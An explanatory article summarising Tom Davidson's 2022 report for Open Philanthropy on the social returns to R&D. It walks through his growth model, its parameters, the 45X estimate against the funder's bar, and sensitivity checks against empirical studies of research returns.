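# Tom Davidson's Report on the Social Returns to Productivity Growth

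## What did the report ask, and what did it find?

Tom Davidson's *Social Returns to Productivity Growth* (2022) is a report on how much good an extra dollar of research and development does. Davidson wrote it for the Global Health and Wellbeing (GHW) team at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. The team funds work on health, poverty and economic growth. The full report came out on 3 July 2022, and a short summary, *Report on Social Returns to Productivity Growth*, followed on 15 July.

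Research and development (R&D) is organised spending on finding and developing new ideas, products and processes. Many economists see it as a main source of growth in total factor productivity (TFP), a measure of how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. If the same workers with the same machines produce more this year than last, TFP has risen.

Economic growth has lifted billions of people out of poverty and improved their health, and some people conclude that speeding it up should be a main aim of philanthropy, or of society at large. The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *Stubborn Attachments* that the best way to improve the long-run future is to maximise the rate of sustainable growth. Many people in Progress Studies, an intellectual movement that aims to understand and accelerate progress, hold a similar view. Davidson set out to test this view by estimating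 a figure that the funder could compare with its other options, such as giving cash to the very poor or funding health programmes that extend life. Davidson used R&D to represent growth-promoting work in general because it looked like an especially promising way to raise productivity, a fairly simple model could handle it, and he expected broadly similar conclusions for other kinds of innovation.

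Davidson first estimates how much a little extra R&D today would raise people's incomes in later years if the amount of R&D in those years stayed the same. He then works out how much welfare the extra income produces.

### The funder's units

A gain in income does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so the second step needs an exchange rate between them. Davidson uses log utility, the assumption that welfare rises with the logarithm of income:

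welfare = k + m × log(income)

The constants k and m drop out of the comparison. A 10% rise in income is worth the same to everyone, whatever they earn, so a dollar is worth 100 times more to someone with a hundredth of the income. Raising 1,000 people's incomes by 0.01% also does roughly as much good as raising one person's income by 10%.

The funder measures everything against the good done by giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, which it calls 1X. According to Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness*, $50,000 was roughly US output per person when the funder adopted the framework. Giving $1 to someone who lives on $500 a year scores 100X, since $50,000 is 100 times $500.

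Comparing health gains with income gains requires another exchange rate. Most of the studies that Coefficient Giving draws on find that people would give up between six months' and ten years' income for one more year of healthy life. At the reference income, that is $25,000 to $500,000. The funder values a year of healthy life at about 100,000 units, the same as raising 200 people's incomes by 1% for a year. It used 50,000 until November 2021, then doubled the figure after reviewing several kinds of evidence, including a survey of poor families in rural Kenya and Ghana whose answers implied that a year of life was worth 2.1 to 3.8 years of income to them. The funder conceded that any exact choice was fairly arbitrary. The choice doesn't affect the comparison between R&D and cash transfers, which both work through income, but it matters a good deal when comparing R&D with health grants.

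### The starting point: Jones and Summers

Davidson's method comes largely from work that the economists Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers presented in 2020. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, ask what would happen if the United States stopped innovating for one year and then carried on with exactly the same projects as before. The country would save a year's spending on innovation. It would also reach every later level of income one year late, and so be a little poorer in each future year than it would otherwise have been. Dividing the loss by the saving gives the return:

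benefit per dollar = (g / r) / (x / y)

Here x / y is innovation spending as a share of national income, g is the yearly growth in income per person, and r is the discount rate, which is how much less a dollar counts for each year it is delayed. US R&D has averaged about 2.7% of output and growth about 1.8%. With a discount rate of 5%, a permanent 1.8% gain is worth 36% of one year's income today, and dividing 0.36 by 0.027 gives a return of $13.30 per dollar of R&D.

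Unlike case studies of famous inventions, a calculation for the whole economy includes failed projects as well as successes and nets out whatever one firm gains at another's expense. But the simple version attributes all growth to R&D, and its estimated return per dollar falls from $66.70 at a 1% discount rate to $9.50 at 7%. Among the likely corrections Jones and Summers consider, a 20-year delay before the benefits arrive cuts the return to $4.90, and counting the investment in new equipment that many inventions need lowers it to between $4 and $5.30. Their conservative estimate is about $5 per dollar, but allowing for longer lives or for product improvements that official statistics miss can raise it to $10 or $20.

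Davidson's 45X and Jones and Summers's $13.30 measure different things, so the first is not a return roughly three times as large as the second. Jones and Summers add up dollars of American output, no matter who receives them, while Davidson adds up welfare across the world's population. He measures welfare on a log scale, so a dollar for someone on the average world income of about $10,000 counts five times as much as a dollar for someone on $50,000. A 0.01% rise in income counts the same for a farm labourer in Malawi as for a surgeon in Boston, though the labourer gains far fewer dollars.

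Davidson also uses a lower discount rate than Jones and Summers, who use 5%. He discounts future welfare by only 0.2% a year, to allow for the chance that extinction or another great disruption ends the benefits. The gap is smaller than it looks, because log utility already gives less weight to a dollar as people grow richer. If incomes grow by 1.8% a year, discounting welfare at 0.2% is equivalent to discounting dollars at about 2%, and at that rate the Jones and Summers formula gives $33.30.

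Other choices lower Davidson's figure. He credits R&D with only part of productivity growth, and in his growth model the percentage gain from today's research fades over time because new ideas are getting harder to find. He also estimates the return to a marginal dollar, one added to what the world already spends, whereas the $13.30 is an average over all spending. Jones and Summers separately estimate the return to a marginal dollar at $3.70 to $11.40, depending on how quickly extra research effort meets diminishing returns.

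### The headline estimate

Davidson's central estimate is that $20 billion of extra R&D, about 1% of what the world spends in a year, does as much good as raising the incomes of 180 million people by 10% for one year. The actual benefit is a tiny gain for billions of people over many decades, which Davidson uses log utility to restate as a larger gain for fewer people. On this estimate, about $110 of R&D buys the equivalent of a 10% rise in one person's income for one year.

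A 10% income rise for someone on $50,000 costs $5,000, so $20 billion given to such people would pay for 4 million rises. R&D achieves the equivalent of 180 million rises, which is 45 times as many and gives the score of 45X.

For someone living on $500 a year, a 10% increase in income costs $50, so $20 billion pays for 400 million such increases. Cash transfers to the very poor therefore score 100X, and R&D is worth 45% as much. These figures are simplified, and Davidson thinks GiveDirectly, a charity that makes such transfers, does somewhat better than 100X, which would widen the gap.

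Both fall far short of the funding bar, the lowest estimated impact per dollar at which the GHW team will normally make a grant. In July 2022 Davidson put the bar at 1,000X, so R&D reached 4.5% of it. The table also shows the cost of doing as much good as one extra year of healthy life, which is 100,000 units divided by the score.

| Use of the money | What $110 achieves, for one year | Score | Cost of the equivalent of one healthy year |
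|---|---|---|---|
| Cash to someone on $50,000 a year | One person's income rises 0.22% | 1X | $100,000 |
| Average R&D | Equivalent of one person's income rising 10% | 45X | about $2,200 |
| Cash to someone on $500 a year | One person's income rises 22% | 100X | $1,000 |
| A grant exactly at the 2022 bar | Equivalent of 22 people's incomes rising 10% | 1,000X | $100 |

The $2,200 figure only converts income gains into an equivalent value in health. Davidson's model leaves out any lives that medical research saves. The figure also depends on how much the funder values health. Under the older value of 50,000 units, a malaria programme that buys a healthy year for $100 would have scored 500X instead of 1,000X, and R&D would have looked about 9% as good as that programme instead of 4.5%.

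In the summary, Davidson calls the 45X estimate very rough and says it could easily be off by a factor of two or three in either direction. A factor of three gives a range from 15X to 135X. The top of that range is still less than a seventh of the bar, but it is above cash transfers, so the estimate's ranking below cash transfers is less certain than the central figures suggest. The range does not account for the larger limitations, chiefly that the estimate leaves out harm from dangerous research and the chance that advanced AI changes how research works.

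The comparison with cash also favors R&D, because Davidson counts the benefits of research for centuries ahead (most of them arrive within the first hundred years) but only the immediate rise in income from a transfer. A family that spends part of its money on livestock or a better roof may be better off for years, and the 100X figure excludes those later gains. Davidson writes that counting the long-run effects of transfers would increase their lead. Comparisons with other grants call for the same caution, because the funder's estimates typically count only near-term benefits.

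Davidson was relatively sceptical that accelerating innovation should be society's first priority. This conclusion applies to funding average R&D directly. Davidson thought the best individual projects, and leveraged spending such as advocacy for better science policy, might do much more good per dollar.

### A moving bar

The 4.5% depends partly on the funder's circumstances. Two of its staff, Berger and Favaloro (2022), explain in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* that the funder could in principle set its bar by ranking every grant it could make over the next 50 years, funding them from the best down, and seeing how good the last one is when the money runs out. Nobody can draw up such a list, so the funder approximates it with a model. The bar still rises when the funder has less money or finds better grants, and falls when it has more money.

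Before 2019 the bar was 100X, the value of cash transfers, and R&D at 45X would have reached almost half of it. In 2019 Open Philanthropy raised the bar to roughly 1,000X, because the charity evaluator GiveWell believed that its top charities, which still had room for more money, were 5 to 15 times as cost-effective as cash. The bar was rising again when Davidson published his report. Two days later, on 5 July 2022, Berger and Favaloro gave a modelled figure of 1,100X to 1,200X, which would put R&D at about 4% of the bar.

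Open Philanthropy made the larger increase in October 2023, raising the bar to slightly over 2,000X. Its assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021, it planned to spend less on global health than it had expected, and its newer programmes were finding better grants. The increase lowered R&D to about 2.3% of the bar. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) announced a small cut, from roughly 2,100X to roughly 2,000X.

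In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (23 July 2026), Coefficient Giving lowered the bar to about 1,000X, its level in 2022–23. It did so mainly because it now expected far more future giving from other donors and from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz that supplies much of its money. It warned that this expectation rested on very volatile assets and might not come true. With the bar at 1,000X, the estimated return to R&D is again 4.5% of the bar.

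Directly funding average R&D falls short of the bar at all of these levels. The level of the bar matters more for projects that multiply the value of R&D. A campaign that brought about $25 of extra research for every dollar it spent would score about 1,125X on Davidson's estimate. That would pass in July 2026, but it is only slightly more than half of what the funder required six months earlier.

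## How does the model arrive at 45X?

Davidson introduces the calculation with a toy example in round numbers. The world spends $2 trillion a year on R&D, and this makes productivity grow by 1% a year. Spending an extra $20 billion in one year raises R&D by 1%, so productivity grows by 1.01% that year instead of 1%. From then on, everyone's income is 0.01% higher than it would have been, which is $1 a year for someone earning the world average of about $10,000.

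The toy example assumes 8 billion people and ignores everything after 50 years, as a crude stand-in for discounting. That gives 400 billion person-years, each with an income gain of 0.01%. Under log utility, a thousand of these gains do as much good as one gain of 10%, so the $20 billion does as much good as raising 400 million people's incomes by 10% for a year. Cash transfers to the very poor would do the same amount of good with the same money, so R&D also scores 100X in this example.

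The real calculation has the same structure, but Davidson uses a model from growth economics to replace two overly generous assumptions in the toy example: that 1% more research produces 1% more progress, and that the gain in income never fades.

### The growth equation

The model is a semi-endogenous growth model, which the economist Charles Jones (not the Benjamin Jones of Jones and Summers) published in 1995. In a model of this type research drives productivity, but each further percentage gain takes more research than the last. Growth can hold steady only while the number of researchers keeps rising. The equation is:

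g_A = constant × L^λ × A^(φ−1)

Here g_A is the yearly growth rate of TFP, L is the number of researchers and A is the level of TFP. The constant scales the result to match observed growth. The exponents λ (lambda) and φ (phi) control how fast the returns to research diminish.

λ covers what happens when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles that year's growth, and if λ is 0, doubling them changes nothing. Davidson uses 0.75, at which a doubling raises growth by about 68%. Economists call the shortfall "stepping on toes". Some researchers duplicate each other's work, some steps have to wait for earlier ones, and the extra people who move into research may be less talented than those already there. For a small increase in spending, λ = 0.75 means that the marginal dollar produces 75% as much progress as the average dollar. Davidson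 thinks anything from 0.4 to 1 is reasonable, and admits that this range rests on little but intuition.

φ covers the effect of past progress on new progress. If φ were 1, A would drop out of the equation, and a fixed number of researchers could keep productivity growing at the same percentage rate forever. When φ is below 1, each further 1% is harder to achieve, perhaps because researchers find the most obvious ideas first. Davidson uses −1.4, which makes the exponent on A equal to −2.4. Each time TFP doubles, the growth that a given research effort produces falls by a factor of 2^2.4, or about 5.3. This is what Davidson means when he writes that ideas become about five times as hard to find. Keeping growth steady would take more than five times as many researchers, because they also get in each other's way. With λ at 0.75, the number has to rise about ninefold.

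### Where the parameters come from

Both values come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares research effort with its results in a range of industries, products and firms, and in the US economy as a whole. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips, which takes more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain as it did in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, the number of researchers has grown by an average of 4.3% a year since 1930, yet TFP growth has not sped up. On these data, raising TFP by 1% takes 41 times as much research effort as it did in 1930.

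There are two ways to explain why so many more researchers have not produced faster growth. Perhaps extra researchers add little because they step on each other's toes, which means a low λ. Or perhaps each gain is much harder to achieve than the last, which means a low φ. The more one of these explains, the less the other has to. For growth to hold steady while the number of researchers rises at a rate n, the two effects must balance:

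g_A = λ × n / (1 − φ)

Historical data on g_A and n determine only the ratio of λ to 1 − φ, so an economist has to assume a value for λ and then work out φ. Bloom and colleagues get φ = −2.1 if λ is 1, and φ = −1.4 if λ is 0.75. The ratio is 0.32 in the first case and 0.31 in the second, so in both cases a 1% rise in the number of researchers sustains about 0.3% growth in TFP.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods for measuring the returns to research, also treats this ratio as what governs long-run growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same pair as Davidson and also notes that the two effects are hard to separate. Davidson could not determine the pair from the data. He chose the one with λ = 0.75 because he thought some duplication and bottlenecks were likely.

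### The productivity gap

Davidson compares a world that gets one extra dose of R&D with a world that does not. The productivity gap, or "TFP wedge" as he calls it, is the percentage difference in TFP between them. It starts at:

initial gap = λ × growth without the extra R&D × fractional rise in R&D

In the toy example this is 0.75 × 1% × 1%, or 0.0075%. The formula gives the example's 0.01% when λ is 1.

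The gap then shrinks, and rearranging the growth equation shows why. Each year's research adds to A^(1−φ), which is A^2.4 with Davidson's numbers, by an amount that depends only on how much research people do that year. A^2.4 therefore works like a running total of all past research. The extra $20 billion adds a fixed amount to the total. Later research is the same in both worlds, so this amount never grows, but the total does, and the extra becomes a smaller and smaller share of it. In symbols, with A_0 for TFP at the start and A_t for TFP at a later time:

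gap at time t = initial gap × (A_0 / A_t)^(1−φ)

In a footnote to the Open Philanthropy report, Davidson uses an extra year of one researcher's work in 1900 to illustrate how the effect of extra research shrinks over time. Suppose that researchers had put in 100 researcher-years by then, and that the extra one yields a hundredth of a new idea. If an idea raises TFP by 1%, TFP is 0.01% higher. By 2000, the total has reached 1,000 researcher-years, or 1,001 with the extra year. The difference is now only a thousandth of an idea, or 0.001% of TFP, because the extra researcher took some of the easier ideas and left harder ones for everyone who came later.

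With φ at −1.4, the gap halves each time TFP grows by about a third, since 1.335^2.4 is 2. At 1% growth a year, each halving takes about 29 years. By the time TFP has doubled, the gap has shrunk from its original 0.0075% to about 0.0014%. The gain in dollars shrinks more slowly, because people are richer by then and each percentage point is worth more.

How long the gap lasts depends on how much research other people do later. If the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, the gap shrinks by λ × 3%, or 2.25% a year. If the number stops growing, the running total of research rises by the same amount each year and takes longer and longer to double, so a gap that halves in the first 100 years needs another 200 years to halve again, and 400 more after that. Today's research is therefore more valuable if research later stagnates, for a given number of people who benefit.

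Davidson's choice between the two pairs of parameters has two opposing effects on the gap. With λ = 1 and φ = −2.1, the gap starts a third larger, at 0.01%, but shrinks faster, halving each time TFP grows by 25%. The larger start matters more over any period likely to interest a funder. Davidson finds that if population levels off after 80 years, the slower decline under λ = 0.75 takes about 5,000 years to make up for the smaller start, even with no discounting.

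### Running the simulation

To turn the gap into welfare, Davidson has to say how many people will be alive to benefit and how much research they will do. His simulation uses these inputs:

- Population grows from 7.9 billion by 0.4% a year, reaches 11 billion in 2100 and then stays there, roughly in line with UN projections.
- R&D spending starts at 2.3% of world output and rises by about 0.05 percentage points a year. It reaches 6% in 2100 and 15.2% in 2300, and levels off at 30% after about 600 years. Part of the rise reflects countries such as India and China doing more research as they grow richer.
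- The number of researchers rises in proportion to spending.
- Initial TFP is at the level that would give steady growth if the number of researchers rose by 3% a year, its average over the last 20 years of the data from Bloom and colleagues.
- Future welfare counts for 0.2% less with each year of delay.
- After the first year, both worlds do the same amount of R&D.

The simulation applies the growth equation year by year in each world, converts TFP into income and income into log utility, and adds up the difference across the population. It assumes everyone earns the global average income, which is harmless under log utility. It also assumes everyone benefits from new research immediately. This is unrealistic, but a 50-year wait would reduce the return by only about 10% because the discount rate is so low.

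The result is that a dollar of R&D does 21 times as much good as a dollar for someone on the average world income.

A rough hand calculation in one of Davidson's appendices shows how a number like this can arise. Suppose R&D costs 2% of output and produces 1% growth. Spending an extra 1% of output for one year then initially raises income by 0.5%. If that gain lasts 15 years before halving, it adds up to 7.5% of a year's income. A gain of 0.25% for the next 30 years adds another 7.5%, and a gain of 0.125% for the remaining 55 years of the century adds about 7%. The total is 22% of a year's income, or 22 times the 1% spent.

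This calculation has no discount rate and roughly follows the other pair of parameters, so its closeness to 21 is partly luck. But it does show why the time horizon matters. Each halving takes twice as long as the one before, so every full stage contributes the same 7.5%, and the total reaches 38 times the cost over 500 years. In the simulation, the discount rate limits how much the later stages add.

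### From 21 to 45

A dollar at the average world income scores 5X, so the simulation's return of 21 becomes 105X. This is very close to the toy example's 100X because the simulation's changes happen to almost cancel out. A longer horizon and a larger population raise the return, while duplicated effort and the growing difficulty of finding ideas lower it. Davidson then makes three adjustments that reduce R&D from roughly the value of cash transfers to less than half of it.

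| Step | Multiply by | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation result, converted to the funder's units | 21 × 5 | 105X |
| Some people never get the full benefit | 0.7 | 74X |
| R&D gets only part of the credit for growth | 0.4 | 29X |
| Higher productivity leads to more equipment | 1.5 | 44X |

The simulation result is equivalent to raising 420 million people's incomes by 10%. Multiplying 420 million by 0.42, the product of the three adjustments, gives 176 million. Davidson rounds this to 180 million, which is the only reason he gets 45X rather than 44X.

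The 0.7 allows for research that never becomes useful everywhere. American work on crops, for example, may not help farmers in a different climate. Davidson assumes that when TFP at the technological frontier rises by 10%, TFP around the world eventually rises by 7%. This could happen if the richer half of the world's people got the full benefit and the poorer half got 40% of it. He calls the figure arbitrary and invites suggestions for a better one.

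The 0.4 is R&D's share of the credit for productivity growth, and it lowers the result more than any other factor. Davidson first takes off 25% for better use of people's talents, based on an estimate by the economist Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues that this accounts for 24% of growth in US output per worker. That leaves 75% for innovation. In a Eurostat survey of 28 countries, R&D made up 55% of firms' reported spending on innovation, and the rest went on things like new equipment and software. Multiplying 0.75 by 0.55 gives about 0.4.

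Davidson gives no separate share of growth to learning by doing, the improvement that comes from practice with a new process. He reasons that practice would eventually stop producing improvements if nobody invented new processes, and that faster R&D would lead to more learning by doing. He also reaches 40% another way. US R&D is 2.7% of output and net investment is 4%, so if the two together cause all growth in proportion to their cost, R&D's share is 2.7 / 6.7. This second estimate adds only limited support, since both methods use shares of spending as a proxy for shares of growth. A dollar of R&D may well contribute more or less to growth than a dollar of machinery.

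The report is also inconsistent about R&D's share. The text and the published result use 0.4, but the full list of assumptions gives 0.5. With 0.5, the score would be about 55X, or 55% of the value of cash transfers.

The factor of 1.5 accounts for capital deepening. Suppose someone invents a drug, like caffeine, that makes everybody slightly better at their job. Haircuts and meals improve straight away. The people who build computers also get better at their jobs, so everyone else gets more and better computers, which raises output again. The simulation includes only the direct effect. In standard growth theory, the total gain in income is the direct gain divided by one minus capital's share of output. That share is about 35%, and 1 / 0.65 is roughly 1.5.

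### Research in 1800

Davidson thinks that R&D did much more good per dollar in the past, and a separate, very rough model suggests that a year of one researcher's work did about 100 times as much good in 1800 as it does today. One reason is that research was scarcer, so far more of the easy ideas were left to find. Davidson pieces together estimates in which the share of output that went to research was 36 to 96 times smaller than it is now.

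The other reason is that early research led to more research. Its successes persuaded people that research was worth funding, and better farming allowed the same land to feed a larger population, some of whom became researchers. Both effects are weaker now. Few people still need convincing that research can be worthwhile, and population growth now depends on how many children people choose to have rather than how many a country can feed.

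To include this feedback, Davidson assumes that an extra researcher in 1800 would have brought all later history forward. He supposes that research then took 0.1% of output, about 1/23 of today's share, which would have supported a million researchers in a world of a billion people. One more researcher would have brought modern technology forward by a millionth of a year, or about 30 seconds.

Davidson values a full year's head start as much as raising a billion people from the average income of 1800, about $700, to today's $9,600. Each person's income must rise by 10% about 27 times to get there, so a millionth of a year is worth 27,000 such rises. He multiplies this by 0.75 for duplicated effort, 0.5 for R&D's share of the credit and 0.7 for incomplete spread, which gives about 7,100. In this model, a researcher-year today costs about $10,000 and achieves the equivalent of 70 rises. Dividing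 7,100 by 70 gives a ratio of 101.

The inputs differ slightly from those behind the 45X. At the main estimate of $110 for each 10% rise, $10,000 of research today would achieve about 90 rises instead of 70. Using that figure, and giving R&D 40% of the credit in 1800 as well, brings the ratio down to about 60.

A larger caveat is that the two sides of the comparison use different models. In Davidson's simulation, extra research today has no effect on later research, so its benefit fades, whereas the head start from 1800 never fades. He accepts that anyone who doubts that the feedback from earlier to later research has weakened so much might prefer a smaller ratio. He thinks the true ratio is above 101, because he counted only a billion beneficiaries and compared years of work instead of dollars. Wages were far lower in 1800, so a dollar bought much more research.

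## How much could the estimate change?

Davidson acknowledges that two of his adjustments are judgement calls: he credits 40% of productivity growth to R&D, and he assumes that the world as a whole gets 70% of any gain at the technological frontier. Many reviewers told him that both figures were too low. They would credit R&D with half of productivity growth or more, and they expected frontier technology to reach everyone eventually. Each adjustment multiplies the result, so the effect of changing it is easy to work out.

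| R&D's share of the credit | 70% spread | Full spread |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 44X | 63X |
| 50% | 55X | 79X |
| 100% | 110X | 158X |

With full spread, R&D overtakes cash transfers once it gets about 64% of the credit. With 70% spread, it has to get 91% of the credit. No combination of spread and credit reaches a sixth of the 1,000X bar.

The reviewers make a good case against the assumption that 30% of the gain never spreads. The model lets research in every country push the frontier forward, and Davidson concedes that this makes the assumption rather harsh. It would make more sense if only American research moved the frontier.

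How much credit R&D deserves for growth is less clear. If all R&D stopped tomorrow, growth would probably continue for decades while firms learned by doing and adopted existing technology. Walmart has improved its logistics, and start-ups have brought new products to market, without reporting much of the work as R&D. Davidson expects these other sources of growth to run out eventually without R&D, but they could still contribute a good deal during the century in which most of the benefits in his estimate arrive.

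### What statistical studies find

Davidson works from the top down: he takes total growth and total R&D spending and assumes how much of one causes the other. Many economists work from the bottom up, looking for links between the R&D of particular firms, industries or countries and their later productivity. They often report a social rate of return, which is the extra yearly output, across the whole economy, from adding a dollar to the stock of R&D. In Davidson's model this is:

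rate of return = λ × TFP growth due to R&D / R&D's share of output

With Davidson's inputs, the social return is 0.75 × 0.4% / 2.3%, or 13%. Estimates in the literature run from 30% to 130%. Even the private return, which counts only what the innovator gains, is typically 20% to 30%. Davidson considers three explanations for why his figure is lower.

Davidson's model may undervalue R&D. But setting λ to 1 and crediting R&D with all TFP growth raises the rate of return to only 43%, so changing these two inputs alone can't produce most of the published range.

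The studies may overestimate the returns to R&D. If firms that do more research also buy more new equipment, a regression can include the effect of the equipment in the estimated effect of research. Economists may also have studied industries where research has unusually high returns.

Or the two rates may not be comparable, because they treat old research differently. In a 2013 study of American firms, Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen estimated a social return of 55%, assuming that R&D loses 15% of its value each year. Davidson's model has no such depreciation, since people don't forget ideas. He calculates that without depreciation, the stock of R&D in the 2013 study would be about three times as large, so the same output would imply a return of about 18%. A similar correction lowers a 1995 estimate by David Coe and Elhanan Helpman from 100% to 67%.

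Davidson thinks that the second and third explanations could together account for the discrepancy. The exercise still moved him towards giving R&D more credit.

Later evidence suggests that his correction for depreciation may be too large. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, study American public research using quarterly data from 1948 to 2021. A simple correlation between funding and productivity could be misleading, since Congress might fund more research during a recession or when a technology already looks promising. They therefore reviewed the major changes in R&D funding at five federal agencies and selected those made for other reasons. They traced productivity for 15 years after each of these unexpected changes.

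More money for nondefence research slowly raised business productivity, with the clearest effects after 8 to 15 years. Part of the rise came from new schools, roads and other infrastructure that state and local governments built over the same period. After removing that part, Fieldhouse and Mertens find that 1% more government R&D capital raises TFP by about 0.11%. The implied return is 140% to 210% a year, with a preferred estimate of 171%. The results for defence research were too imprecise to show whether the effect was positive.

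These figures assume that R&D depreciates by about 16% a year. After subtracting depreciation, the preferred return is 155%. When Fieldhouse and Mertens repeated the analysis with no depreciation, it was still 123%. Removing depreciation made the stock of R&D larger, as in Davidson's correction, but it also raised the estimated effect of a 1% increase in that stock from 0.11% to 0.18%. Davidson held that effect constant. If the same is true of private R&D, the 55% should fall by much less than two-thirds.

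The 123% and Davidson's 13% are the same kind of rate, but they describe different research, so it would be a mistake to multiply 45X by nine. Nondefence government work is only about a fifth of American R&D, and 34% of federal spending on it goes to basic research, compared with 6% of private R&D spending. The 123% also includes only gains within the United States, and it is an average over a period that includes the space race. When Fieldhouse and Mertens leave out NASA's budget, the central estimate barely changes in most versions, but it becomes much less certain.

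A fairer comparison needs a rate for all R&D. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, argue that their result is compatible with a 55% return on private R&D and the 67% that Jones and Summers calculate for American R&D as a whole. Clancy (2025), in *May 2025 Updates*, a bulletin on innovation research, checks this by weighting private, defence and other public R&D by their shares of spending:

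54% × 55% + 26% × 25% + 20% × 175% = 71%

The agreement is less impressive than it looks. Nobody has measured the 25% for defence precisely. The 67% comes from simply dividing income growth of 1.8% by an R&D share of 2.7%, which assumes that R&D causes all growth. Davidson starts from TFP growth of 1% and credits R&D with 40% of it, which explains most of the gap between 67% and 13%. His later adjustment for extra equipment closes some of that gap.

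A rough calculation from the same numbers gives some support to Davidson's choice to credit R&D with 40% of growth. Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute at least a fifth of postwar business productivity growth to nondefence government R&D. In Clancy's sum, this research makes up 35 of the 71 percentage points, or about half the total return. If it also provides half of R&D's contribution to growth, all R&D accounts for about 40% of growth. Its shares of the return and of the contribution to growth needn't match, but a high return on public research is at least compatible with Davidson's choice.

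### A steeper welfare function

A more general function than log utility allows a 10% rise in income to be worth more to the poor than to the rich:

welfare = (income^(1−η) − 1) / (1−η)

The parameter η (eta) controls how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. As η approaches 1, the utility function becomes logarithmic. Some economists have estimated from people's choices that η is about 1.5.

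In 2022 a critic applied this value to Davidson's model and concluded that it cut the value of economic growth by 90%. Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy then found an error in the critic's spreadsheet, and correcting it reduced the cut to about 25%, from 169X to 130X. The 169X starting point is higher than 45X because the critic was valuing productivity growth in general and had removed the deductions that apply only to R&D.

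The smaller figure understates the change, because a steeper function also raises the value of a poor person's dollar in the funder's units. With η at 1.5, the value of a dollar is proportional to 1 / income^1.5. Someone on $500 has a hundredth of the reference income, so a dollar is worth 100^1.5, or 1,000, times as much to them as to someone on the reference income. The value of cash transfers therefore rises from 100X to 1,000X, while the value of growth falls from 169X to 130X. Growth goes from 1.69 times as good as cash to 0.13 times as good, a fall of 92%, which is close to what the critic first claimed.

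The same change would put R&D at about 35X, or 3.5% of the value of cash instead of 45%. That probably exaggerates the fall, because Davidson's simulation gives everyone the average world income and so misses the extra value that a steeper function places on gains to the very poor. The 1,000X bar would also need recalculating, since simple cash transfers would now meet it.

The critic also separately adjusted for unequal growth. In the United States since 1976, the rich have had larger percentage gains than the poor, and allowing for this cuts the value of growth by 36%, to 108X, even under log utility. The same adjustment would lower the figure for R&D from 45X to 29X. But American growth was exceptionally unequal in this period, while many poor countries have grown faster than rich ones. The data also cover all income growth, and growth from research may be distributed differently.

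New products could raise the estimate instead. Between 1990 and 2020, average real income in the United States rose from about $40,000 to $60,000. Davidson imagines offering someone on $40,000 in 1990 a choice between $60,000 to spend on 1990 goods at 1990 prices and the average 2020 income to spend on 2020 goods at 2020 prices. Many people would take the second option for the internet and smartphones, even though some services cost more in 2020. If so, the rise in income understates how much they gained from technology.

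The size of the correction depends on how much people would pay. Suppose a person would need $80,000 of 1990 goods to be as well off as in 2020. Under log utility, going from $40,000 to $80,000 is worth 1.7 times as much as going from $40,000 to $60,000. A correction of that size would raise the estimate for R&D from 45X to about 77X.

### Futures without stagnation

In Davidson's main scenario, productivity growth eventually falls towards zero, because population levels off while ideas keep getting harder to find. He also estimates the return in three futures where growth continues, reusing his rough hand calculation in which spending 1% of output initially raises income by 0.5%. The table gives the total undiscounted benefit as a multiple of the cost. The last column applies the 500-year ratio to the 45X estimate.

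| Future | Benefit over 100 years | Benefit over 500 years | Implied score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth stagnates | 22 | 38 | 45X |
| A larger share of people do research | 15 | 15 | about 18X |
| Ideas stop getting harder to find | up to 50 | up to 250 | about 300X |
| Population keeps growing | up to 50 | up to 250 | about 300X |

More research in the future makes research today less valuable, because later researchers catch up sooner with today's extra discoveries. If a rising share of researchers keeps growth steady, the productivity gap halves every 15 years instead of shrinking ever more slowly, and the total benefit never rises much above 15 times the cost. Davidson gives this scenario no extra weight because his main scenario already includes a large rise in R&D's share of output.

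If ideas stopped getting harder to find, the gap would not shrink. Income that stays 0.5% higher adds up to an extra 50% of a year's income after 100 years and 250% after 500. Davidson finds this assumption implausible because new ideas have taken more and more effort to find since 1930.

Population growth gives the same total if the number of people who benefit doubles every 15 years while the gap still halves over the same period. This would require a hundredfold increase in population within a century, so the figure is an upper limit. Some growth is possible, since cultures with high birth rates may come to make up more of the world, and the UN's high projection has population rising until 2300. But a much larger future population would also raise the value of many other projects with lasting effects.

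Davidson rounds the upper limit to a sevenfold increase. This would lift R&D to 315X, about three times the value of cash but only 31.5% of the 1,000X bar. Applying his usual 0.2% discount rate to the hand calculation brings the ratio down to about five. Combining the sevenfold increase with the more generous assumptions of half the credit and full spread would give a score of about 550X. To reach the bar, R&D would need about 91% of the credit for productivity growth, as well as full spread and the sevenfold increase. A fourth future, in which AI or some other technology takes over much of research, could raise the return much further.

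### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

Some people in Progress Studies doubt that stagnation has much to do with the supply of ideas. Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, has suggested that research institutions may have become worse. If so, reform might restore much faster growth.

Davidson accepts that institutions may have declined somewhat, but doesn't think they declined enough to explain the data. The research effort behind each 1% of productivity growth has risen 41-fold since 1930. If worse institutions explained the whole rise, institutions as good as those of 1930 would give TFP growth of about 40% a year today. Even a sixfold decline in institutions, with harder ideas explaining most of the rise, implies that better institutions could raise growth to around 6% a year. A smaller decline is easier to believe, and would mean that Davidson's model makes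 the benefits of research fade too fast. He also suspects that the data overstate the growth in the number of researchers, and guesses that correcting this would multiply his result by between 1 and 1.5.

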